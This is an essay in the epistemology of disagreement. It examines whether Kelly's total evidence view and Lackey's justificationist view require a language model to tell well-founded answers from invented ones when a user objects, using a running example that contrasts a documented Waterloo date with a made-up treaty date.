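# Whether justificationist norms for disagreement require self-knowledge that language models lack

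## The question and the terms it needs

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what someone should believe after learning that an equally capable person has reached a different conclusion. On one family of views, the answer depends on how good one's own reasons were, so a person may keep a belief they had strong reasons for but should give up one they had weak reasons for. The family is named after Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view, and Thomas Kelly's total evidence view is much like it. Philosophers wrote these norms for people, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also meet disagreement constantly, mostly from users who tell them that they have made a mistake. It is unclear whether a model can satisfy such a norm if it cannot tell its strong reasons from its weak ones.

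Suppose a user asks a model when the Battle of Waterloo took place. The model replies "18 June 1815" and states a confidence of 95%. The user then asks when two minor German states signed a certain customs treaty. The model replies "14 March 1834", again with 95%. Thousands of documents in the model's training text give the date of Waterloo, but none gives the date of the treaty, and the model has made up a plausible one. The user answers each reply with "that is wrong" and gives no reason.

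Under a norm that lets strong justification stand, the model should keep the documented date of Waterloo and give up the invented date of the treaty. The Waterloo reply is a well-founded answer, meaning that it comes from a process that is reliable for questions of that kind. The treaty reply is a merely fluent answer, which reads just as confidently but has no reliable process behind it. A model that always or never gives way will get one of the two cases wrong, so it has to respond differently to the same objection. It could happen to do this just by being stubborn about battles and yielding about treaties. It is harder to make the model's response depend on how well-founded its answer is, and the dispute is over whether this requires the model to be able to tell which answers are well-founded.

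### Disagreement and the evidence it supplies

First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed question. Higher-order evidence bears on how well someone has handled the first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example of a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her evidence does support this. Then she notices her altitude, and she knows that pilots who do such calculations at that height get them right only half the time, because thin air impairs their reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has, but it is higher-order evidence that she may have miscalculated, and it would seem reckless of her to fly on as if she had not noticed it.

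Philosophers have not settled on a definition of higher-order evidence. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, observes that the term has been used for at least two things: evidence about whether one responds reliably to evidence, and evidence about which opinions one's evidence makes rational. The first sense matters more for the treaty date. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, add that disagreement can be both higher-order evidence and direct evidence about the disputed question. "That is wrong" suggests that the model has misjudged its evidence, but it is also testimony about the date, which would be evidence even for a listener who had no opinion.

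An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed as oneself on a question and as likely to be right about it. Matheson's *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* describes peers as being in equally good epistemic positions, which doesn't require them to have the same evidence. A model seldom has enough information to determine whether its user is a peer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) suggests that this may matter less than expected, because when neither party has any reason to believe that either is better placed, the right response is plausibly the same as between known peers.

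Steadfastness is keeping one's view with little or no loss of confidence after learning of a disagreement. Conciliationism is the view that disagreement with a peer requires moving substantially towards the peer's opinion. Its best-known example is David Christensen's restaurant case. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of the bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen holds that each should give the two figures roughly equal credence. They should not settle on $44, which neither has reason to believe. This verdict rests on a principle that conciliationists call Independence, which forbids discounting a peer's opinion on grounds that come from the disagreement itself or from the reasoning under dispute.

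Some illustrative figures show why the stated confidence doesn't help in the running example. Suppose the user judges such answers correctly 95% of the time, and makes errors independently of the model's. If the model's answer had a 95% chance of being right, the probability of a right answer meeting a mistaken objection would be 0.95 × 0.05, and the probability of a wrong answer meeting a sound objection would be 0.05 × 0.95. These are equal, so the objection should lower the model's confidence from 95% to 50% for both Waterloo and the treaty. Suppose instead that the starting chances reflect how the model came by each answer, say 99.9% for famous dates and 10% for invented ones. After the objection, the date of Waterloo has about a 98% chance of being right, and the treaty date less than 1%. A conciliationist can accept all of this. The dispute is about what the model may base the 99.9%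 on. Independence lets it use a track record on famous dates, but not the bare fact that 1815 still looks right.

### Justification, defeat and access

A defeater removes or weakens a belief's justification. Rebutting defeaters are evidence that the belief is false, while undercutting defeaters weaken the link between the evidence and the belief, as when someone learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red. Matheson treats disagreement as a source of undercutting defeat, even where the original reasoning was faultless. In Matheson's example, a graduate student writes a sound proof and sends it to several professors, half of whom reply, without explanation, that it fails. Matheson thinks it plausible that the student can no longer justifiably believe the conclusion on the basis of the proof. The Waterloo answer is in something like the student's position. If Matheson is right,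 it still has good grounds, but they no longer justify it.

The treaty answer raises an odder problem because it may have had no justification to defeat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes defeaters that are facts outside the believer's perspective from defeaters that are mental states within it. No training document gave the treaty's date, and that is a fact of the first kind. Such defeaters normally prevent a justified true belief from being knowledge without affecting its justification. Whether the treaty answer was justified in the first place depends on what one thinks justification is.

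Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what lies within the believer's perspective, and in many versions on what the believer could discover by reflection. Externalists deny this. The most familiar externalist theory is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows it. A reliabilist can call the Waterloo answer justified and the treaty answer unjustified without considering anything the model could report about either. An internalist will ask what within the model's perspective supports the first answer but not the second. The internalist is asking for access, which is the ability to tell, from one's own position, whether one's belief is justified. Access to one's reasons does not guarantee this ability, because someone can know all their reasons and still misjudge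 how good they are.

Epistemologists also distinguish having good reasons for a belief from basing the belief on them. Smithies, in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a pilot who knows the distances and how much fuel is in the tank, calculates correctly, and concludes that there is enough for a detour over the Grand Canyon. If the pilot had skipped the calculation and trusted to luck, the same reasons would have been available, but the belief would not have been based on them. Similarly, a user may give a model a document containing the treaty's true date, and the model may print that date only because of how the question happened to be phrased. A norm that lets a strongly justified answer stand despite disagreement presumably concerns the reasons the answer is based on.

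A response to new information can be reasonable even when the belief that survives it is not. For example, if the user were known to object to everything, it would be reasonable for the model to keep its belief about the treaty date after an objection, even though that belief would be as unreasonable as it was before.

### What a model computes

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a language model produces text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each a number. An embedding layer turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that places the token in a space where tokens used in similar contexts lie close together. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each of which revises every token's vector in light of the others. The intermediate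 numbers are the model's activations. A final layer turns the last block's output into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the formula p_k = exp(x_k/T) / Σ_i exp(x_i/T) converts the logits x into probabilities.

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator chooses. If there are only two possible tokens and their logits differ by 2, the favoured one gets a probability of 88% at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next. When asked who directed *Fight Club*, a model may produce "David" on one pass and "Fincher" on the next. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer repeat this loop many more times.

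The loop assigns probabilities to tokens, and nothing in it is a degree of belief in a proposition. Keeling and Street show how awkward it is to derive a degree of belief from token probabilities. The probability of the token "Yes" doesn't fully capture the model's confidence that Fincher directed the film, because "sure" and "absolutely" affirm it too. Even when those are added, some probability remains on irrelevant words. Excluding the irrelevant words requires deciding how to treat "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude without being a yes or a no. Rewording the question also changes all the probabilities.

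The model generates the stated 95% as it generates any other text, including the date, by sampling a continuation of the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes the prompt from one experiment that asks for confidence in this way. The model receives the question, the answer options and its own earlier answer, and is told to pick one of ten classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which covers 90% to 100%. Both answers in the running example would fall in that top class, though on another run the model might pick a different one. In a fuel gauge, a float in the tank moves the needle as the fuel level changes. The model's architecture has no comparable part connecting "95%" to whatever produced the date.

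Training can build a partial substitute. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, forms a representation of confidence just after its answer and uses it later when prompted for a rating. When they transplanted that representation from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. The rating can therefore reflect an internal state, but it is still a further output. The state may be wrong about the answer, and putting it into words can introduce more errors.

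### Belief, evidence and justification in a machine

All of these norms concern beliefs, and whether models have any is disputed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the most sceptical view. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have literal meaning only given certain intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind. If they are right, the model never said that Waterloo took place in 1815, so the user has nothing to disagree with. Keeling and Street are less sceptical and think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence. But in 2024 they found the evidence inconclusive, and warned that the usual ways of measuring such states might not track them even if they exist.

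Other views ask less of a believer. Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it, holds that a system has beliefs if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it does. This presupposes neither consciousness nor much intelligence. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also consider the system's internal workings, and argue that models meet key conditions of the leading philosophical theories of representation. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed that an internal state should count as a belief only if it satisfies accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, this means that such states should generally be true, fit together, occur across many subjects, and help to produce what the system does.

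The interpretationist standard now has a fairly direct test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) gave each model 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the replies to infer a single hidden number for each case, the supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other replies. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the hidden number is a belief.

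Their finding is also limited to whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, and a made-up date can be consistent with many other outputs. A model that gives the date 14 March 1834, bets on it and plans around it believes it in the interpretationist's sense, but that does not make the belief better justified. They also found that reasoning text written earlier in a conversation explained about half of the variation in the probabilities that two models gave for the same case. The user may therefore be contradicting a belief that the model expresses in this conversation but would not express in another.

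One can also assess a model's answers without settling any of this. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs, but still distinguishes a model's statement that Paris is the capital of France from its statement, made without tracking data, that a package will arrive on Tuesday. The package claim is unjustified whatever is happening inside the model. In this functional sense, a model's "belief" is whatever stable state or disposition leads it to give an answer and act on it, and its "justification" is the support the answer actually has. "Evidence" is harder to define. It clearly includes text in the conversation, but it is less clear whether it includes the training text, which shaped the model and which the model cannot consult. A complete sceptic can treat all three terms as shorthand, but still needs to know which answers a model should stand by when a user objects.

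### Meeting the norm, knowing it, being guided by it

Whether a model can do what the norm requires involves three questions, and people often mistake arguments about one for arguments about another. The first is whether the model can meet the norm, keeping the answers that have good grounds and giving up those that lack them. The second is whether it can know that it meets the norm. The third is whether the norm can guide it, meaning that the model responds differently because the grounds differ.

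Meeting the norm, being guided by it and having self-knowledge are separable. A model that defends its claims about battles and gives up its claims about treaties, purely because of the subject, responds correctly in the running example, but neither the norm nor anything connected with it has guided those responses. If the training text repeated a popular myth about a battle, the model would defend the myth too. Another model might have an internal signal that runs low for invented dates and makes it readier to retract them, while its reports about its own reliability are worthless. That model has guidance of a sort but lacks self-knowledge. A third might correctly class the treaty date as a guess when asked, but still defend it as soon as a user objects. An externalist may be content with a model that reliably meets the norm by whatever means. Anyone who thinks that a norm binds only those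 who can follow it will also require guidance, but showing that guidance needs self-knowledge takes a further argument.

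## Kelly's total evidence view and the problem of knowing one's reasons are good

Thomas Kelly's total evidence view is a natural place to look for that further argument. On this view, people can keep most of their confidence when a peer disagrees, provided that they judged the evidence well. Kelly also comments on whether people who judge well can tell that they have. He arrived at the view in two steps, and he took the second after thinking about what such people cannot tell.

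### Standing firm because one was right

Kelly took the first step in 2005, arguing in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that a peer's dissent does not by itself make it unreasonable to keep a belief. Kelly's definition of peers also requires them to have the same evidence. The usual argument for giving way is that the two parties are in symmetrical positions, so neither can justify preferring their own opinion. Kelly replies that the symmetry may not be complete, because one of them may have judged this particular body of evidence better. Just as a chess player can beat an equally skilled opponent, someone can read the evidence correctly on one occasion without being the better judge of evidence.

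This is a right-reasons view. If two peers draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, the one whose conclusion the evidence supports may keep it, and the other should revise theirs. Neither has to show the other which conclusion the evidence supports.

Kelly supports this claim with an example about Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about rational choice that divides philosophers into "one-boxers" and "two-boxers". He imagines a world with exactly our arguments, in which everyone who has studied the problem happens to be a one-boxer. Kelly doubts that a student there should reach a different conclusion from a student here, since the student there can easily imagine reasonable people who find the case for two-boxing persuasive. A tyrant could also produce unanimity by killing all the two-boxers, but that would not improve the case for one-boxing.

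In the 2005 paper, Kelly does consider whether a peer's opinion might be further evidence, but he worries that this would count the same evidence twice. An insurance company uses a driver's age as a guide to recklessness, but if it knew how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would learn nothing more from the teenager's age. Similarly, someone who already has all the evidence behind a peer's belief may learn nothing from the belief itself. Kelly does not think this argument is decisive, and he leaves the question open.

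### The rejected proof

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, a shortened version of a 2010 paper, reaches the opposite conclusion, that even the party who judged correctly must usually revise their view somewhat. The main example is a mathematician who, working alone, proves a conjecture that the profession regards as wide open. The proof is sound and the mathematician recognises it as a proof, so he is justified in being practically certain. A respected colleague then studies the proof with great care and declares it unsound. A second, third and fourth colleague each independently do the same, and eventually the whole profession rejects it.

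The mathematician would be unreasonable to remain practically certain after that, because the profession's verdict, though misleading, is still evidence. Kelly then argues that even the first colleague's verdict must have carried some evidential weight. If it had carried none, the mathematician would have entered the second office as confident as before, and could have ignored the second verdict for the same reason, and so on through the whole profession.

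Kelly's explanation is that the mathematician has no God's-eye view of who has judged the proof correctly. Giving no weight to a colleague's verdict amounts to treating it as certain that the colleague has slipped, and nobody is entitled to that certainty, even when the colleague has in fact slipped. Kelly compares the mathematician to someone who reasons flawlessly while drunk but still has good grounds to trust that reasoning less.

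The mathematician shouldn't fall back to having no opinion, however. Kelly's main target is the equal weight view, a strong form of conciliationism on which each peer's opinion counts the same. Suppose that the evidence makes a hypothesis only 20% likely. One person reads it correctly and is 20% confident, while a peer misreads it and is 80% confident. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50% whatever the evidence supported, because once the two opinions are known, the evidence no longer affects the result. Kelly finds this hard to believe. The view also seems to make reasonable belief too easy to achieve. If the evidence supports 30%, and two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%, then 80% becomes the reasonable opinion once they learn of each other's opinions and average them.

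### What the enlarged evidence contains

What the parties should believe after they meet depends on all the evidence they then have, which Kelly calls E*. It consists of the original evidence E, the fact that one peer is confident that the hypothesis is true, and the fact that the other is equally confident that it is false. Kelly had already described much the same collection in his 2005 paper, where he pointed out that E remains part of the evidence after the opinions are added. If E strongly favours the hypothesis and the opposing opinions carry about equal weight, E* should favour it too.

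The new claim is that E* favours the hypothesis less strongly than E did. Kelly argues that adding two balanced opinions increases the share of the evidence that supports having no view, so the reasonable confidence falls between 50% and the level E supported. Ordinary probability doesn't obviously support this. If one opinion quadruples the odds on a hypothesis and the other cuts them to a quarter, the odds end up where they began. The argument from the God's-eye view seems to give a better reason for the drop. A peer's dissent is evidence that E was misread, and even the person who read E correctly cannot rule out having misread it.

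Kelly gives no formula for weighing E against the opinions, and denies that there is a general answer to which matters more. Some illustrative figures show why the answer varies. Suppose the proof on its own puts the odds in favour of the conjecture at 10,000 to 1, and each colleague who independently rejects it divides those odds by four. After one rejection the odds are 2,500 to 1, so the mathematician should remain almost as confident. After four they are about 39 to 1, and after seven the opinions outweigh the proof and the conjecture is more likely to be false than true. But if six of the seven had simply taken the first colleague's word, the odds would still be about 2,500 to 1. Kelly stresses independence because people who share a view have often learned it from the same teachers.

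First-order evidence can also far outweigh opinion. Suppose one of the friends in the restaurant case announces a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill. The other can dismiss this almost entirely, however good the friend's record, because what they both know about the bill makes the answer absurd. Conciliationists agree with the verdict, but those who accept Independence have to explain it differently.

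In other cases E provides so little that the two views agree. Two spectators with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race from equally good positions, and each sees a different horse win. Kelly accepts that both should suspend judgement. Each had only the look of the finish to go on, and once they tell each other what they saw, the two appearances together favour neither horse.

It is unclear which of these cases a language model's answer resembles. If the training text counts as part of the model's evidence, the Waterloo answer is like the proof. Thousands of documents support it, so one unexplained "that is wrong" should barely lower the model's confidence. For the treaty there is no first-order evidence, only the model's opinion against the user's. Kelly agrees with the equal weight view that opinion should settle a question when there is nothing else to go on. The total evidence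 view would then give the right verdict on both answers.

If the model's evidence includes only what it can use in the conversation, the two answers look more alike. Each date simply came out, much as each horse simply looked to be ahead, and the model should perhaps suspend judgement about both. It might do better by recalling other facts, such as that Napoleon escaped from Elba early in 1815 and was a prisoner on Saint Helena by the end of that year, which leaves little room for a different date. But a model that can invent a treaty's date can also invent the negotiations that led up to it, so supporting details help only if they are well founded.

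Kelly's peers also have the same evidence and have discussed it, whereas the user in the running example gives no reason and may have a reference book open. Kelly already accepted in 2005 that one should defer to someone who has relevant evidence that one lacks. The total evidence view therefore yields a clear verdict about the Waterloo answer only if we assume that the user knows nothing relevant beyond the training text.

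### "Not utterly blind"

In arguing that the mathematician should concede something, Kelly says that someone who responds reasonably to the evidence is typically "not utterly blind" to having done so, although it isn't perfectly transparent to them either. Because it isn't perfectly transparent, the mathematician has to lower their confidence. One would expect their partial awareness to explain why they may keep most of it, but Kelly doesn't say so.

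Kelly grants that the colleague may feel just as sure that the proof is unsound, and that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning from the inside, so a special feeling of certainty can't be what sets the mathematician apart. In Kelly's view, it doesn't follow that good and bad reasoning justify their conclusions equally well. Nobody can therefore show that a language model fails Kelly's norm just by pointing out that it has no feelings of certainty, or that it states 95% for both dates. But Kelly also describes the mathematician as correctly recognising the proof as a proof, and attributes great strength to a proof that someone has recognised in this way. Recognition seems to be more than being right and different from feeling sure. There are at least three ways to understand how much recognition the norm demands.

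On the least demanding reading, justification alone suffices. The mathematician may keep most of their confidence because the proof is sound and the belief rests on it. The recognition usually comes with a sound proof but isn't required. This fits the 2005 paper, where how reasonable each party is depends on who in fact read the evidence correctly. On this reading a model needs no self-knowledge. If the documents about Waterloo justify its answer, it may stand by that answer when the user objects, and if nothing justifies the treaty date, it should give the date up, even if nothing inside the model distinguishes the two cases. An observer could use the norm to grade the model's responses, but the model might be unable to use it to choose them.

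A second possibility is that the norm requires some recognition, which may be fallible. Most of Kelly's wording suggests this. In the example with 20% and 80%, the person who reads the evidence correctly does so because they recognise that it makes the hypothesis unlikely. Similarly, when Kelly describes someone who reasonably concludes that a friend is a worse judge, the conclusion rests on an accurate appreciation of the evidence. But Kelly never describes anyone who has the justification without the recognition, so the wording doesn't settle the question. A mathematician might carry out every step of a sound proof validly, even though their sound and unsound proofs have always struck them as equally good. This mathematician may be as steadfast as the original one if justification alone suffices, but must concede more if recognition is also required.

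In the running example, this reading requires something in the model that differs between Waterloo and the treaty because the support for the two dates differs. How demanding that is depends on what counts as recognition. An internal confidence signal that is high for documented dates and low for invented ones might be enough, even if the model cannot report it. A stricter version would require a justified judgement that the evidence supports the answer. Kelly leans towards the stricter version in a passage from his longer 2010 text, quoted in Cohen's *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, where he writes that someone who directly appreciates that their evidence supports a belief thereby also has support for thinking the belief reasonable. A model that states 95% confidence for both dates seems to lack that judgement, though it may still have the signal.

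On the most demanding reading, the agent must be able to follow the norm, so the difference between the answers must guide what the model does when the user objects. A model might satisfy the recognition reading but not this one if its internal signal distinguishes the two dates but it apologises for both whenever the user objects. Such guidance need not involve self-knowledge.

Kelly's own text gives this reading the least support. Kelly discusses a seminar participant who comes to think less of an opponent's judgement, and admits that it may be very hard to tell from the inside whether the opponent's replies are really weak or the participant is being dogmatic. Kelly insists that it still matters which is the case. Someone who wants the norm to bind only agents who can follow it therefore needs a premise that Kelly doesn't supply, and the requirement it sets must be weak enough for people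 to meet. If following the norm required always being able to tell whether one's reasons were good, the mathematician would fail too, and on Timothy Williamson's anti-luminosity argument so would everyone else.

The recognition reading seems to fit the 2011 paper best, though recognition might require very little. If this reading is right, Kelly's view rules out a model that has no ability to distinguish its well-founded answers from its merely fluent ones, but it does not require a model to identify reliably which is which.

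### The party who is wrong

A critic may object that the colleague who mistakenly rejects the proof also thinks they have judged it correctly, and can cite Kelly's norm as a reason to stand firm. Kelly raised this objection in 2005 and answered that the colleague would be wrong. Only the person who has read the evidence correctly meets the norm and is reasonable, and it may take hard intellectual work to find out which of the two that is.

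This seems a fair answer to the question of who meets the norm, but it is less satisfying to anyone who hoped the norm would help them decide what to do. A model that applies the norm to the treaty date will conclude that it should stand by 14 March 1834, unless it has some sign that this answer differs from the one about Waterloo. Without such a sign, it cannot tell that its conclusion violates the norm.

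### Cohen's argument from unavailable differences

Stewart Cohen turns this dissatisfaction into an argument. Suppose Ann has read the evidence correctly and is 20% confident, while her peer Ben has misread it and is 80% confident. Cohen starts from a principle Kelly accepts, that how Ann should revise depends only on what her evidence supports. He adds that her evidence doesn't settle whether Ben's opinion is reasonable. If it did, she could ignore him, and there would be no puzzle.

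In one case, the evidence permits more than one reasonable degree of confidence, and Ben's is reasonable too. Cohen thinks Ann should then split the difference. In a second case, Ben's opinion is unreasonable, and Kelly thinks Ann should not split the difference. What Ann should do would then depend on whether Ben is reasonable, which she cannot determine from her evidence. That contradicts the principle they started from. Cohen concludes that Kelly's claim must be rejected and that Ann should move to 50% in both cases.

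Kelly could resist the premise that Ann should split the difference when both opinions are reasonable, having argued against something close to it. If two people with the same evidence hold slightly different degrees of confidence, and each recognises that the other's is reasonable too, Kelly sees no reason for either to change. Cohen replies that two opinions can be equally reasonable without being equally accurate, and that Ann has no reason to think hers is the more accurate one.

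Kelly could also argue that Ann's evidence bears on whether Ben is reasonable. On the view that Cohen quotes, evidence that supports a conclusion can also support the claim that the conclusion is reasonable, at least for someone who appreciates the evidence's force. Cohen rejects this view. We can know that a thing's looking red is evidence that it is red without looking at the thing, and looking at it does not further confirm that connection. And if Ann's evidence did show that Ben was unreasonable, she could disregard him altogether, which the total evidence view does not allow.

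Kelly's longer paper suggests that the symmetry would break if Ann has more reason to trust her reading than Ben has to trust his. Cohen replies that Ann may have known her reading was correct before she met Ben, but presumably doesn't know it afterwards, so she may lose that advantage once they disagree. Cohen adds that even if Ann is better justified in trusting herself than Ben is in trusting himself, it does not follow that she is justified in trusting herself more than she trusts Ben.

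In their review of *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, which includes Cohen's paper, Bogardus and Brinkerhoff (2015) suspect that Cohen confuses evidence supporting a claim with a person seeing that it does. They suggest that a difference in the evidence might entitle Ann to stand firm even if she is unaware of the difference, though they report intuitions on both sides. This is the same disagreement as the one between the justification and recognition readings. If Cohen is right, the fact that thousands of documents give the date of Waterloo can help entitle the model to resist the user only if that fact, or some trace of it, is among the things the model has to go on.

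Even so, the access that Cohen wants is a condition on standing firm, and he doesn't require Ann and Ben to be able to identify the right response. All of Ben's evidence, including Ann's opinion, seems to support 20%, so Cohen suggests that Ben should move to 20%, although Ben is in no position to know that this is the right figure. Ann, who was right all along, should move to 50%. Cohen admits that this may look odd, but says the disagreement gave Ann misleading evidence and Ben good evidence. He also sketches an alternative on which Ben may reasonably settle at 50%, because Ben's general reliability is some evidence for his own opinion. If the first suggestion is right, a norm can require a particular response from someone who cannot tell that it is required, so a model that cannot tell that its treaty date is invented may still be obliged to drop it.

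### Elga's bootstrapping argument

Kelly quotes at length Adam Elga's argument about repeated disagreement. Suppose that you and a friend are peers, and that whenever you disagree you may be 70% confident that your friend is the one who is wrong. After many disagreements, you should be extremely confident that your friend has made most of the mistakes, and so that you are the better judge. But you have checked none of the answers independently. You have only noticed that your friend keeps disagreeing with you, which is no evidence that you are better. Elga calls this result absurd and concludes that you should have given the two opinions equal weight from the start.

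Kelly agrees that Elga's argument refutes any policy of always giving one's own opinion extra weight, but the total evidence view isn't such a policy. It gives your opinion no fixed weight, and in some disagreements it would make you more confident that you are the one who is wrong. It does allow you to conclude that a friend is a worse judge if, in case after case, your position really was better supported and you appreciated why, and Kelly sees nothing absurd in that. After a semester in which someone defends flimsy arguments and answers objections badly, it can be reasonable to stop regarding them as a peer, even if your only evidence is how they handled the disputed questions. Kelly concludes that Elga's argument proves too much, because it would rule this out.

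Kelly's reply depends on the judge appreciating the evidence accurately, and a language model is a hard case for it. Suppose a model disagrees with a user about 100 dates. It has good grounds for 60 of its answers and made up the other 40, about which the user is right. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can drop the 40 and might reasonably conclude that it knows the other 60 better than the user does. If it can't, it will count itself right about all 100. Kelly can still say that the model was entitled to keep the 60 good answers, but not that this count is evidence of who the better judge is. Elga's worry seems right for a model that can't tell the difference at all, even if Kelly has answered it for people who can.

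### Right-reasons views after Kelly

Some philosophers think Kelly conceded too much in moving away from his 2005 view. Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that people can reasonably hold many false beliefs when their evidence is misleading, but never false beliefs about what rationality requires. If this Fixed Point Thesis is right, their total evidence on that subject can never be misleading, and the peer who judged the shared evidence correctly should stick to their opinion.

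Titelbaum derives the thesis from the claim that akrasia is irrational, where akrasia means believing or intending something while believing that it is irrational to do so. Suppose someone's evidence rules out a belief, but misleading testimony could make it reasonable for them to think the belief is required. They would then be irrational either way, because adopting the belief would go against their evidence and not adopting it would be akratic. Titelbaum avoids this result by denying that the testimony could ever make the mistake reasonable. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) argues against the thesis. It starts from the natural thought that a belief on any subject can be both reasonable and mistaken, and acknowledges that this creates a puzzle when the subject is rationality itself.

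Titelbaum restricts the thesis to truths that one can know a priori, that is, without observation, so it doesn't directly cover the running example. If Frank writes a requirement of rationality on a napkin and someone misleads you about what he wrote, you may have a false belief about a requirement without being irrational. One may be able to know a priori whether a body of evidence supports a conclusion, but not whether any training document gave the date of a treaty. A model that mistakes an invented date for a remembered one is wrong about its own history, which is more like being wrong about the napkin. Titelbaum also allows that rationality may require only what is sufficiently obvious or accessible to the agent, so even a right-reasons view could include a condition about access.

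Brian Weatherson defends a similar position by attacking an assumption behind its rivals. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) argues that many popular views assume that once someone has made a judgement on the basis of some evidence, the fact that they made it replaces the evidence. The evidence then has no further weight, just as a driver's age has none once the insurer knows how the person drives. For a language model, that would leave only the fact that it had produced a date and called it 95% certain, which is equally true of Waterloo and the treaty. Weatherson thinks this principle is false. *Normative Externalism* (Weatherson 2019) adds that the reverse is true, so that the judgement has no further weight once the evidence is taken into account. This comes close to Kelly's worry about counting the same evidence twice. If the evidence is what matters, the two answers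 still differ after the model has given them, whether or not the model can tell.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, also argues that the equal weight view is hard to believe consistently. Many capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it should, by its own standard, become less confident of it. The right-reasons view does not have this problem. Kelly noted in 2005 that many respected peers rejected the paper's thesis, but the thesis itself implied that their disagreement was no reason to give it up. Kelly did not claim much credit for this consistency, since someone who gave up the thesis under social pressure could afterwards call that the reasonable response to disagreement.

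These views still face the complaint that they offer no guidance, since telling people to believe what the evidence supports doesn't help those who have misjudged it. According to a review of *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson answers a similar complaint in ethics with a dilemma for those who say that people should follow the standards it is rational for them to accept. If these critics insist on guidance, they must tell people to follow whatever principles they happen to hold, however bad. If they tell people to accept the principles that the evidence supports, they offer no more guidance than Weatherson does. Similarly, instructing a model to retract only the answers it has reason to doubt won't help with the treaty date if the model can't detect that reason. An instruction to retract any answer in which it has low confidence is easier to follow, but would leave in place an invented date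 in which it has high confidence.

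## Lackey's justificationist view and what an agent knows about itself

Unlike Kelly, Jennifer Lackey explicitly requires self-knowledge of people who stand firm in a disagreement. On her justificationist view, someone who keeps a belief that a peer rejects needs strong justification for it and must also know something about their own condition, such as that they are sober and awake. This kind of self-knowledge is less demanding than the ability to tell good reasons from bad, so one might expect a language model to acquire it more easily.

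### Two conditions for standing firm

In *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (2008), Lackey divides earlier views into nonconformism and conformism, which correspond roughly to steadfastness and conciliationism. She thinks both are wrong to give peer disagreement the same force in every case. She developed her alternative in a longer paper of the same title (2010) and in *What should we do when we disagree?* (2010).

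In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong says that Lackey's alternative requires no revision when someone holds a belief with a very high degree of justified confidence and also has personal information, meaning knowledge about their own condition that they lack about the other party's. Lackey's examples include knowing that one is not depressed, exhausted or suffering side effects from medication. Besong thinks justification matters more than confidence, because confidence that exceeds one's justification is no reason to stand firm. The model's 95% confidence in its treaty date would therefore give it no reason to stand firm.

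Lackey counts two parties as peers if they would have regarded each other as peers before the dispute. She objects that definitions requiring identical evidence turn peers into "epistemic clones". Her definition fits the running example better than Kelly's, because the user and the model have different evidence.

Lackey supports the view with everyday cases. In one, she is working out how many members of her department will attend a conference, and a colleague, Harry, denies that 2 + 2 = 4. In another, she says that My Thai, a restaurant where she has eaten for years, is on Michigan Avenue, and a neighbour who also knows it well says that it is on State Street. She thinks she is entitled to keep her belief in both cases. But when two friends get different figures for a restaurant bill, she agrees with Christensen that both should become less confident in their figures.

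Another case shows that a single experience can justify one claim strongly and another hardly at all. Lackey glances out of a library window and says that a magpie has just flown past. Her friend Eva, who was also looking, says that nothing did. Lackey thinks she should not insist that it was a magpie, or even a bird, but may remain sure that *something* flew past. Similarly, a model might be entitled to insist on the date of Waterloo but not on the hour of the first shot, on which witnesses disagreed.

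### How a peer stops being a peer

Barker (2019), in *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement*, reconstructs the reasoning behind the restaurant case. Either Lackey or her neighbour is wrong about which street the restaurant is on. People who have eaten somewhere for years are unlikely to get its location wrong unless something is seriously wrong with them at that moment. Lackey knows that she has slept well, has not been drinking and has no history of memory lapses, but she doesn't know this about her neighbour. The best explanation is therefore that something is wrong with the neighbour. She stops treating him as a peer on this question, and his opinion loses most of its weight.

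The neighbour's dissent is at first a defeater for Lackey's belief. Lackey's personal information, together with her strong justification, then defeats that defeater. Further information could reverse the result again, for instance if she remembered a notice that the restaurant was about to move.

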